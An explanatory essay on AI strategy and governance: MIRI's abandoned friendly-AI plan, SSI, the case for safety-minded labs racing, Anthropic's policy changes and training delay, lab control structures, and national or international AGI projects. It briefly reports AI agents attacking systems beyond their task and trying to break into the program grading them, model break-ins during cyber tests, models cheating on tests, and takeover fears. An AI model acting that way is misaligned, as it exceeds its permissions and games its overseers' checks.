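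He was also unimpressed by the institute as an organisation. Its staff claimed to reason unusually well, but they had few achievements an outsider could verify and little support from recognised experts. Muehlhauser accepted several of these criticisms and described what the institute was doing about them. Karnofsky later became much more worried about AI, and Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he went on to lead, gave MIRI millions of dollars.

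At the 2013 meeting, the argument had moved on to how much of an AI the team would have to design with safety in mind. Amodei asked about a vision system, perhaps one from Google, that had learned from data in a way nobody could follow in detail. Yudkowsky was basically happy to put such a part inside a friendly AI, as long as people understood the learning algorithm and the part only formed beliefs about the world. He was more nervous about parts that chose actions, and most nervous about parts that chose how the AI would rewrite itself, because one error there could permanently change the AI's purpose. He doubted that anyone could add friendliness to a large finished system.

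Steinhardt thought that statistical testing might provide enough assurance. Yudkowsky agreed that after a thousand good draws from a barrel, the next draw from the same barrel was very likely to be good too. But a superintelligence could do things that no earlier version could, so its behaviour would in effect come from a different barrel. METR's doubts about Anthropic's tests are a milder form of the same worry.

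### Could anyone know that the team was sane enough?

Dai worried more about the people than the design. In 2012 he asked how anyone could ensure that a friendly AI team would be sane enough. Defenders of the institute often said that it had not committed to building anything, and that it could investigate whether friendly AI was feasible and give up if it wasn't. Dai thought even the investigation was risky. Researchers might overestimate their abilities, refuse to abandon years of work, or grow attached to being the people who would save the world. If most of the team voted to stop, a member who disagreed could leave and start a new project with what the team had learned.

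Shulman answered that the ability to stop was one of the main reasons for having such a team. A small group chosen for the purpose could adopt very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. A company with investors and customers would find that harder. This is a good reason to prefer a dedicated team to an ordinary company, but it gives outsiders no way to judge whether a particular team has the self-control it claims.

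Dai took up the subject again in 2013. He argued that a friendly AI would depend on a number of new philosophical ideas, and he saw no way for anyone to become justifiably confident in them quickly. The proposed safeguards would double the project's cost or multiply it several times. For example, having a second team independently repeat all the first team's reasoning would take about as many people again. Each safeguard would put the careful project further behind the careless ones.

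Muehlhauser asked whether Dai would still prefer an AI that had received 120 points of safety effort to one that had received 40. Dai said this was unclear, because an almost friendly AI could be worse than one indifferent to people. An indifferent AI might kill everyone, but an AI that cared about keeping people alive and had a mistaken idea of a good life might keep them alive and miserable forever. Dai suggested a different kind of research, on how to make the best of an AI that was not quite friendly if people had to use it to prevent something worse.

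He also thought that an attempt could do harm even if the team behaved perfectly. It would take money and talent from other approaches, and its ideas and code would probably leak. A public bid to build the first superintelligence would tempt competitive people to try to build one sooner, and the team would find it awkward to campaign against AI while building one. Yudkowsky had argued against holding back in his 2006 chapter. He thought that deliberately not working on friendly AI could help in only a few circumstances, and that in many others it would make no difference or do harm.

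Dai worried most that MIRI's workshops and papers would interest clever people in problems close to those of AGI, and that some of them would care more about the problems than about safety. He asked how MIRI would get everyone else to stop if it later concluded that the whole attempt was too dangerous. Muehlhauser doubted that even Yudkowsky was self-confident enough to press on against mounting evidence of danger, but this didn't address how to stop the others. One well-known episode supports Dai's worry. The founders of DeepMind, which later became part of Google, met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through MIRI's 2010 conference.

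### Why MIRI gave up

In the 2013 conversation, Muehlhauser guessed that the easiest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", but he thought a safe AI would need a very different architecture. Over the next few years, the leading developers invested in large trained networks. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could add friendliness to a finished system of this sort. A small team with a different design would have had to complete the theory and also overtake the industry.

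MIRI kept trying for some years. In about 2017 it began new lines of research that it hoped would lead to AI people could understand from the start. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new results private by default. At the end of 2020 it reported that the new research had largely failed and that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had enough hope in it to make it MIRI's main work. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, put policy and public communication ahead of research, because MIRI now thought alignment research extremely unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI had once planned to build the first superintelligence, but it now wants governments to stop everyone from building it. Its paper *The Problem* (2024) predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

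This partly answers Dai's concern, since MIRI did abandon a line of work in which it had invested years. But it stopped because the research was not succeeding, which is an easier decision than the one Dai feared, giving up a design that seemed nearly finished. Because MIRI kept the work secret, outsiders also cannot judge how far it got, or whether it failed because the problem was too hard or because the team was too small.

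Some small groups work on the theoretical half of the plan but don't aim to build the AI themselves. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), for example, is a non-profit led by researchers from cryptography and other fields. Cryptographers took a vague idea, such as a secret message, defined exactly what an attacker must be unable to learn, and designed systems that meet the definition under stated assumptions. RESI wants to do the same for AI safety, including proving what is impossible. Somebody else would then have to use its results, an arrangement Yudkowsky had little faith in.

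### What training costs mean for a small team

A team that still wanted to build a friendly AI would need much more money than the institute imagined. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. At that rate, a budget that pays for a leading model today would cover 42 per cent of one next year and 7 per cent of one in three years. Better algorithms let a small team reproduce an older model cheaply, but that is little help to a team trying to come first.

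Byrnes thinks this obstacle may apply only to the present kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that researchers have yet to discover a simpler and far more powerful way of learning, similar to the one the human brain uses. He cites the cortex as proof that such a method exists. People with much the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors invented science and industry without a more intelligent species to imitate, and a brain runs on about 20 watts. Byrnes therefore expects an AI of this kind to need surprisingly little computing power.

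Byrnes also expects very little warning. Language models became useful long before they could match an expert, because they started by imitating what experts had written. An AI that had to work everything out for itself would have no such head start, so it might look unimpressive until its makers had solved nearly all the problems. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would then take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, which ten people could do in at most three years.

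Byrnes argues that such a method could exist even though nobody has found it yet, since every successful method in AI was unknown until somebody discovered it. This makes his scenario possible but gives little idea of how likely it is. A small team would also have to discover the method before the large companies did, which have far more researchers and increasingly capable AI to help them search.

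Byrnes presents the scenario as a danger to prepare for. The 30 person-years cover making the system capable, but not giving it good goals. If ten careful people could build it, ten careless people could too, and regulators would struggle to notice either group. The small-team plan would work in this scenario only if the careful group had solved the problem of goals beforehand.

### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

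One company has revived much of the original proposal. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In its founding statement, SSI promises "one goal and one product" from a small team without the distraction of product cycles. It plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety "always remains ahead", but the statement does not explain how SSI would measure that.

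SSI has a small staff but a lot of money. According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), it has roughly 50 people and has raised about $8 billion, or $160 million per person. It raised $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, and $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. Nvidia did not disclose the last figure, which Verdict attributes to Bloomberg. NVIDIA (2026) says that access to its newest systems will increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Even a team founded to avoid commercial pressure therefore now depends on a large company for chips.

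SSI has faced other pressures too. Meta reportedly tried to buy it in 2025, and when that failed, Gross, then SSI's chief executive, left to join Meta. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (August 2026) reported that investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, said a first model was about to appear. By 25 November, more than two years after its founding, SSI had released no model, product or paper.

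FutureSearch gives SSI a 3 per cent chance of releasing or announcing anything in 2026, and a 40 per cent chance of still having shown the public nothing by the end of 2028. It expects SSI to have a model as good as the leading ones in about June 2030. If Jack Clark's forecast is right, AI at another company could have been building its own successors for a year and a half by then. SSI might still come first if it has found a better method, and Sutskever says it has research "worthy of scaling up".

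Sutskever has moved somewhat towards Karnofsky's position on testing. In late 2025 he said that even a direct route to superintelligence could involve releasing it gradually, which would let people find some faults before the system became too powerful to correct. Dai's question about the team still has no public answer. Nvidia says it got rare access to the research before it invested, but it also supplies the hardware. Other outsiders have no model or paper to examine, so they know less about the safety of SSI's work than about Anthropic's, which METR has at least reviewed.

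## Should safety-minded companies try to get there first?

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic shared many of the Singularity Institute's fears but chose to compete with the largest technology companies. They hoped that being among the leading AI developers would let them make AI safer than it would be without them.

### The argument for leading

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing would stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later in a lawsuit between them. They launched OpenAI in December 2015. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because campaigning for safety would not be enough.

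Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls reasoning that the danger from AI depends on what its builders do, unlike the fixed odds on a pair of dice. He thought a company that built AI carefully could therefore lower the risk and draw the rest of the industry into what he calls a "Race to the Top".

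The argument depends on five claims, and evidence could count against any of them.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI is coming soon, whether or not any one careful company builds it | Progress slows a lot when a careful company holds back |
| The builder's care makes a large difference to the risk | Careful and careless builders have the same failures |
| A careful company can lead without making the race much faster | Rivals speed up in response, or learn from its models |
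| A leader can do more for safety, by studying the strongest models, setting norms and spending its lead on precautions | Outsiders can study the models too, rivals ignore the norms, or the lead is too short |
| The company will stay careful when care becomes expensive | It drops its promises when they begin to cost it something |

In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley thinks it would be a bad bet for Anthropic to stop alone if things have an 80 per cent chance of going right when Anthropic builds the decisive system and a 60 per cent chance when anybody else does.

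That assumes Anthropic's presence changes neither figure. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of finishing first, its taking part raises the chance of a good outcome from 60 per cent to about 67. But if an extra competitor makes everyone hurry, and this lowers both figures by more than seven points, the world would be safer without Anthropic in the race.

### Careful companies as competitors

Some history suggests that this drawback is real. People who feared a reckless AI race have repeatedly responded by starting another company that joined it. DeepMind's founders had worried about AI from the start, and Google bought the company in 2014. Altman and Musk then founded OpenAI partly because they did not want Google to win. Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Sutskever left it to start SSI.

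Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but says the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He adds in a footnote that a company can set an example without being the leader, although less effectively. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, responds to this concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks Anthropic's standards of responsibility are still far too low, and he argues that the company could make much the same case from second place.

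Leaders can also help their rivals directly. In distillation, a company trains its own model on a better model's answers, so a leader's progress makes it cheaper for others to follow. Dearnaley suspects that Chinese developers have begun to fall behind because OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder. If he is right, some of the earlier pressure from China came from the American companies' own models.

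### How long are the leads?

In an essay passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei has an interest in these figures, because any delay looks more generous when the lead is short.

Independent measurements also show that the leads are short. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's Capabilities Index when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026. It scored five points more than the previous best, GPT-6 Astra, a gap equal to about four months of progress at the usual rate. Eight days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Google's Gemini 4 is also among the strongest public models. In May, Epoch estimated that models anyone can download were about four months behind.

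Comparing released models can understate a company's lead. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's account of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had in February 2026 but did not make generally available until June. By October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The gap was about eight months counting from February, but an outsider counting from June would put it at four. Both figures cover only one skill, and Z.ai may also have had its model for some time before releasing it.

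These leads support the claim that powerful AI is coming no matter what any one company does. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI would still have a model about as capable. The claim was weaker in 2015, when far fewer groups were trying to build powerful AI. It became stronger partly because people who believed it built the industry.

A short lead also leaves little time for safety work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A company three months ahead that stopped for a year would end up nine months behind if its rivals kept going. By Amodei's figures, no company's lead is long enough to give it the time he wants, so he asks governments and competitors to slow down too. The AI Futures Project thinks the world needs even longer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting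 to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China.

### What a place at the front allows

Amodei argues that researchers need strong models to learn from, and he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine". He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act as coherent agents, so studying them to prevent a takeover would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

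Amodei's main example is a mid-2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to break into the program that was grading it. Nobody could have learned about this behavior from the models of 2023. The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

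Safety researchers do not necessarily have to work for the company that owns the model. METR, which has no frontier model of its own, investigated the Hugging Face incident. Chen and colleagues' agents did most of their alignment research on small models. Outsiders often cannot study the strongest systems because the owners keep them private, but owners can grant access. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors working inside the company, roughly the access its employees have. To the extent that this works, it reduces the need to build a frontier model in order to study one.

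The case for setting norms is stronger. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which described the safeguards it would need before training or releasing more dangerous models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit they had set.

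Amodei says such practices can spread through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. He also points to the embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to in early September 2026. Later that month, the White House published a voluntary accord that recommended similar steps. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

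Other companies might have adopted some of these measures anyway, since governments and the public were asking for them. Even so, the sequence fits Amodei's account, though it leaves open whether companies will keep to a norm that makes them fall behind their competitors.

### What happened to the promises

OpenAI's best-known promise was its 2023 pledge to give its new team for aligning superintelligence 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that share.

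Anthropic's 2023 policy went further by committing the company not to train more dangerous models unless it already had adequate safeguards, even if that meant stopping alone. In February 2026 the company dropped the unilateral commitment. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic had hoped that rivals and governments would adopt similar binding limits, but they had not. The new policy called for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

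The reasoning has some merit, because if the most careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful may set the pace. But this was always the obvious difficulty with a promise to stop alone, and such a promise has no effect until stopping would hurt the company. Companies can also copy one another's exceptions as well as their precautions. OpenAI had already given itself a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

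Anthropic has also accepted a competitive disadvantage for the sake of safety. Between February and June 2026 it offered Mythos only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence while it improved the model's safeguards. Amodei told a critic, in the post that Constantin reports, that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The restriction gave defenders time to repair software, but Anthropic's own engineers were already using Mythos, so delaying customers' access may not have slowed the development of the next model.

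OpenAI has stopped training at least once. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare. By then, staff at several companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Anthropic endorsed the petition and Amodei signed it. Many people in the race evidently want it to slow down but do not think they can slow it alone.

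### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

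Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a delay of that length would use up half of it. But Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay would postpone dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The gap is so large because only one training run is on hold, and other companies have not stopped. Researchers can still find better algorithms and improve existing models, then use what they learn in the postponed run when it starts.

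A delay of two or three days would matter little by itself, but the stated purpose is to make this model harder to steal and better aligned, and six weeks could be enough for useful work on both. Outsiders will need access to check whether Anthropic succeeded, by testing how well the model is protected from theft and how it behaves.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's post, one asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would use its chips for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. That possibility offers some protection against an outright lie, but less against a real delay that required the company to give up little.

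Amodei also announced that, for an experimental period, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. This may have more effect than the longer delay to pretraining because it interrupts the feedback loop at every new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

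These measures also have to be weighed against how fast the company is developing AI. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. A company working at twice the speed can take a six-week break and still do far more in a year than it used to.

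### "Not a safe AI company"

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The signatories say that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for rules that suit it and using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

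More than 1,000 people had signed the statement within a week, including the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Nate Soares, now MIRI's president. Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories rarely agree about AI. For example, Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants people to build AI as fast as possible, while MIRI wants nobody to build superintelligence. The statement is therefore good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but the signatories could not agree on who should build AI instead.

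The Center for AI Safety's announcement adds that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage. But Anthropic's filing for its share sale, quoted by Carpenter (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, warns investors too. It says the company may not notice a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred". Anthropic hopes to slow down at the right moment, and noticing an acceleration late could make it miss that moment.

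Amodei had answered most of these charges in October, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI made a similar list. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research and the February change of policy. He also cited a draft law that would have overridden parts of state law, and the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

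Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business from before his call to slow down, and that the new safety policy gave Anthropic flexibility it needed. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft law and the remark better. Calvin had also objected to Anthropic's letter to Congress, which said the model break-ins during cybersecurity tests were best understood as the result of a configuration mistake. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and in its own analysis attributed the break-ins partly to alignment problems. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the letter better too.

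He responded by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including the Mythos delay, strict safeguards against biological weapons, a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies and support for a Californian safety law when regulation was unpopular. He repeated this defence in his November essay, twelve days after the statement, but admitted to many mistakes.

Both sides can be largely right, because one compares Anthropic with its rivals and the other considers whether it is safe enough. Anthropic has a longer record of costly precautions than most companies, and its models cheat less than most rivals' in Gray Swan's tests, though more than OpenAI's latest. But METR's reviewers thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models were not yet very capable. If the whole industry is moving too fast, being more careful than its rivals does not make a company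 safe.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Soares says he is unsure whether it can be right to build something that threatens everyone on the grounds that others would build it less safely. He is confident, however, that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, Amodei's calls for a slower race count in his favour, but a draft law that weakened the states' powers counts against him.

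Others object to letting Amodei set the terms of a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would stay in front. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that companies could do more safety work without losing commercial ground. His interest in such a rule is a reason for someone else to write it, though it doesn't make the rule a bad one.

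### Who could make a company stop?

Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report. An October article in Fortune, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains who controls the company:

- A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic's shares, elects a majority of the board.
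- The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else.
- They keep this vote even if they give away 80 per cent of their wealth in the company, as they have pledged to do. It lapses if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days.

Outside shareholders therefore could not vote to replace a board that chose safety over profit. They could still sell their shares, which would hurt employees who own stock and make it harder to raise money. Anthropic also has to pay for the computing power it has agreed to buy, which would be hard if it stopped growing. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor who stands to make billions from the sale, has said publicly that he fears Anthropic and AI are advancing too quickly for society to control, according to a New York Times report quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O.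 Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

The same arrangement protects the founders if they judge badly. A trust that elects most of the directors could in principle force a change of course, but its powers can be amended. Outsiders also cannot know whether the trustees would confront founders who had made the company successful.

OpenAI has shown how legal control can fail. In November 2023 the board of its non-profit parent, which had full authority over the company, dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him to be candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them, which could have left the board in charge of a company with almost no staff. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

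OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, now appoints the directors of the business. The business is a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to consider its mission as well as its shareholders. At the time of the restructuring, the foundation owned about 26 per cent of the business and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The foundation's safety committee can block the release of a model. But the two boards began with nearly the same members, so the directors of the business were largely supervising themselves. The new structure also would not have prevented the staff revolt of 2023.

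Google DeepMind is less independent than either. After selling the company to Google, its founders spent years seeking a legal structure that would limit Google's control over powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the shareholder votes. DeepMind's leaders can argue for caution, but they could not keep Google out of a race that Alphabet wanted to win.

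None of these arrangements affects the Chinese developers, who answer to their own owners and government. Z.ai's promise in Seoul was voluntary, like those of the American companies, and nobody can enforce it. An American company that slows down is therefore relying on Z.ai and its other competitors to catch up slowly or to choose restraint for their own reasons.

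## Should governments or an international body build it?

Unlike a company, a government can order other AI builders on its territory to stop. It could then build the most advanced AI itself, build it with its allies, or help set up an international body with the sole right to build it.

### The case for joint control

By 2009 several writers had called for regulation to slow AI down. Others replied that competition between countries would make regulation fail, and some pointed to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) discussed how AI differs from the nuclear case. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that states have more to gain from controlling AI together than they had from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find joint control harder to achieve.

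Governments have more to gain from cooperating on AI than on nuclear weapons. A new nuclear power leaves the others able to retaliate, while an intelligence explosion could endanger every state at once, through an accident or through the winner's dominance. The first five nuclear powers first tested their bombs between 1945 and 1964, with gaps of three to eight years. In an intelligence explosion, a country only a few months behind might be many generations of technology behind, so the leader might be able to disarm it safely.

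AI research would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. A bomb needs rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, but AI research needs only skilled people and computers, and inspectors would have to monitor both across whole countries. Violations would also be harder to punish. Other states can impose sanctions on a country that breaks a nuclear treaty, but a country that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be too strong for sanctions to matter.

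Inspection looks easier now than it did in 2011, because leading models require enormous data centres full of specialised chips. This advantage would disappear if someone found the method Byrnes expects, which learns like a brain and needs little computing power.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expects collaboration to reduce haste, allow more safety work, make violent conflict less likely and help builders share ideas about control. He also wants agreement early, while nobody knows who will lead, because everyone then has a reason to want the winner to share the benefits.

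### Three designs

The best-known call for a national project came in 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, with long-term government contracts for AI and data-centre companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar case that year in *Situational Awareness*, arguing that a coalition of democracies should support the American effort.

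A second design would merge all the leading AI projects in the United States and allied countries. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines this idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) but does not propose a constitution for it.

The third design gives one international body a monopoly on advanced AI development. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes this, with member states banning such development everywhere else. The most detailed plan is "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It is named after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

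| | National project | Merged Western project | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | One government, or companies under contract to it | Undecided, but the US government would be closely involved | Countries and private investors, with 52% for the United States |
| Staff | Mostly researchers from existing companies | Researchers from the merged projects | One or more companies under contract |
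| Security | The country's own security services | Mainly US government protection | Founding members each hold part of the encrypted model |
| Inspection | The same government, largely in secret | Depends on the checks written into its rules | A board of member countries |
| Builders outside | Stay ahead of them | No Western rivals, but China could continue | Members stop their own frontier training, and countries that refuse lose AI-related trade |

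### How rivals might respond

A country that tried to win the race might provoke an attack. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman start from the assumption that makes a national project attractive, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If the United States were about to gain such an advantage, China and Russia would see its project as a threat to their survival.
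2. They would have reason to attack its data centres or chip factories before it finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons.
3. They might accept the risk of retaliation, because the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war.
4. The project would be safe from attack only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know about it, or thought they could still win.

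The first of these escapes contradicts the reason for racing, since the race seems necessary because rivals are informed. A project of this size is unlikely to stay secret. If rivals think they can win, the race is close and the United States might lose it.

AI might instead improve armies gradually, so that no rival ever has to choose between attacking and surrendering. That would lower the risk of war but also weaken the case for a national project, because a country that came second could catch up.

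In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that no state would make a bid for dominance, because it would expect its rivals to spy on the project, sabotage its training runs and, if that failed, bomb its data centres.

Deterrence of this kind requires each side to know how close the other is and which step would bring an attack. Nuclear tests were hard to hide, but a model can improve unseen inside a known data centre. A rival might therefore strike too late, or attack a project that was no threat. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in 2025 that the scheme needed changes before it would meet the conditions for deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

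Katzke and Futerman think that states could avoid all this, because the race is a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers that both hold back, and races only if it expects the other to. Here is an example with invented payoffs for one state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
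| State races | 6 | 3 |

Winning alone is worth only 6 because the winner might lose control of its AI. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, a government gets 10p on average by holding back and 6p + 3(1 − p) by racing, so holding back is better when p is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Inspections help by raising p. But if a government thought that winning alone was worth 12, it would race however much it trusted its rival. Cooperation therefore depends on persuading governments that they might not control what they build.

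It also depends on whether inspectors can recognise a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman expect such a project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That looks doubtful in 2026, when companies sell versions of their most capable models to the public. Inspectors would need to know what a data centre's chips were doing, as well as where they were.

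### One Western project or several?

A merged Western project would end most of the racing between American companies. According to Forethought, this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because regulation could also slow the companies down, and competition gives them some reason to publish safety research and expose one another's faults.

Fewer projects would also mean fewer chances of a fatal mistake. If each of five projects had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be 23 per cent. A single project with the same standards would carry a 5 per cent risk. This calculation leaves out any project in China.

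Pooling Western chips in a single project might lengthen the American lead over China, and the project could spend the extra time on safety. But China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause the work.

It is unclear whether a single government project would be more secure than several separate projects. It would have fewer systems to defend and could expect the government's best protection, but it would also be a more valuable target. Despite the Manhattan Project's extraordinary secrecy, Soviet spies obtained information that helped the Soviet Union build the bomb it tested in 1949.

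Forethought's main objection is that a single project could concentrate power at home. When several companies compete, each has to sell its best models to keep up, and each has experts who can spot misconduct at the others. A single project could keep its best systems for itself. Its leaders might even make those systems secretly loyal to a few people, and hardly anyone outside would have the skill to find out. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly argues that an AI able to defeat foreign armies would give its controllers enormous power over their own country.

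Peterson, Miller and Duettmann also distrust central control. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), they look for ways to reduce catastrophic risks without it, which they think first requires much better computer security.

Supporters of a single project can answer that its founders could limit its power by letting other companies adapt and sell its models, forbidding it to lobby or buy media companies, and publishing its risk assessments. Forethought accepts that such rules would help but asks what would make a very powerful project obey them. Competition forces a company to keep selling its products, while a monopoly can change its policy. Forethought thinks merging the projects would probably do more harm than good, but that nobody should be confident either way.

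This objection is weaker if competition would not last anyway. If one company used self-improving AI to get far ahead of the others, there would still be a single project, but without any of the rules governments might have written for it.

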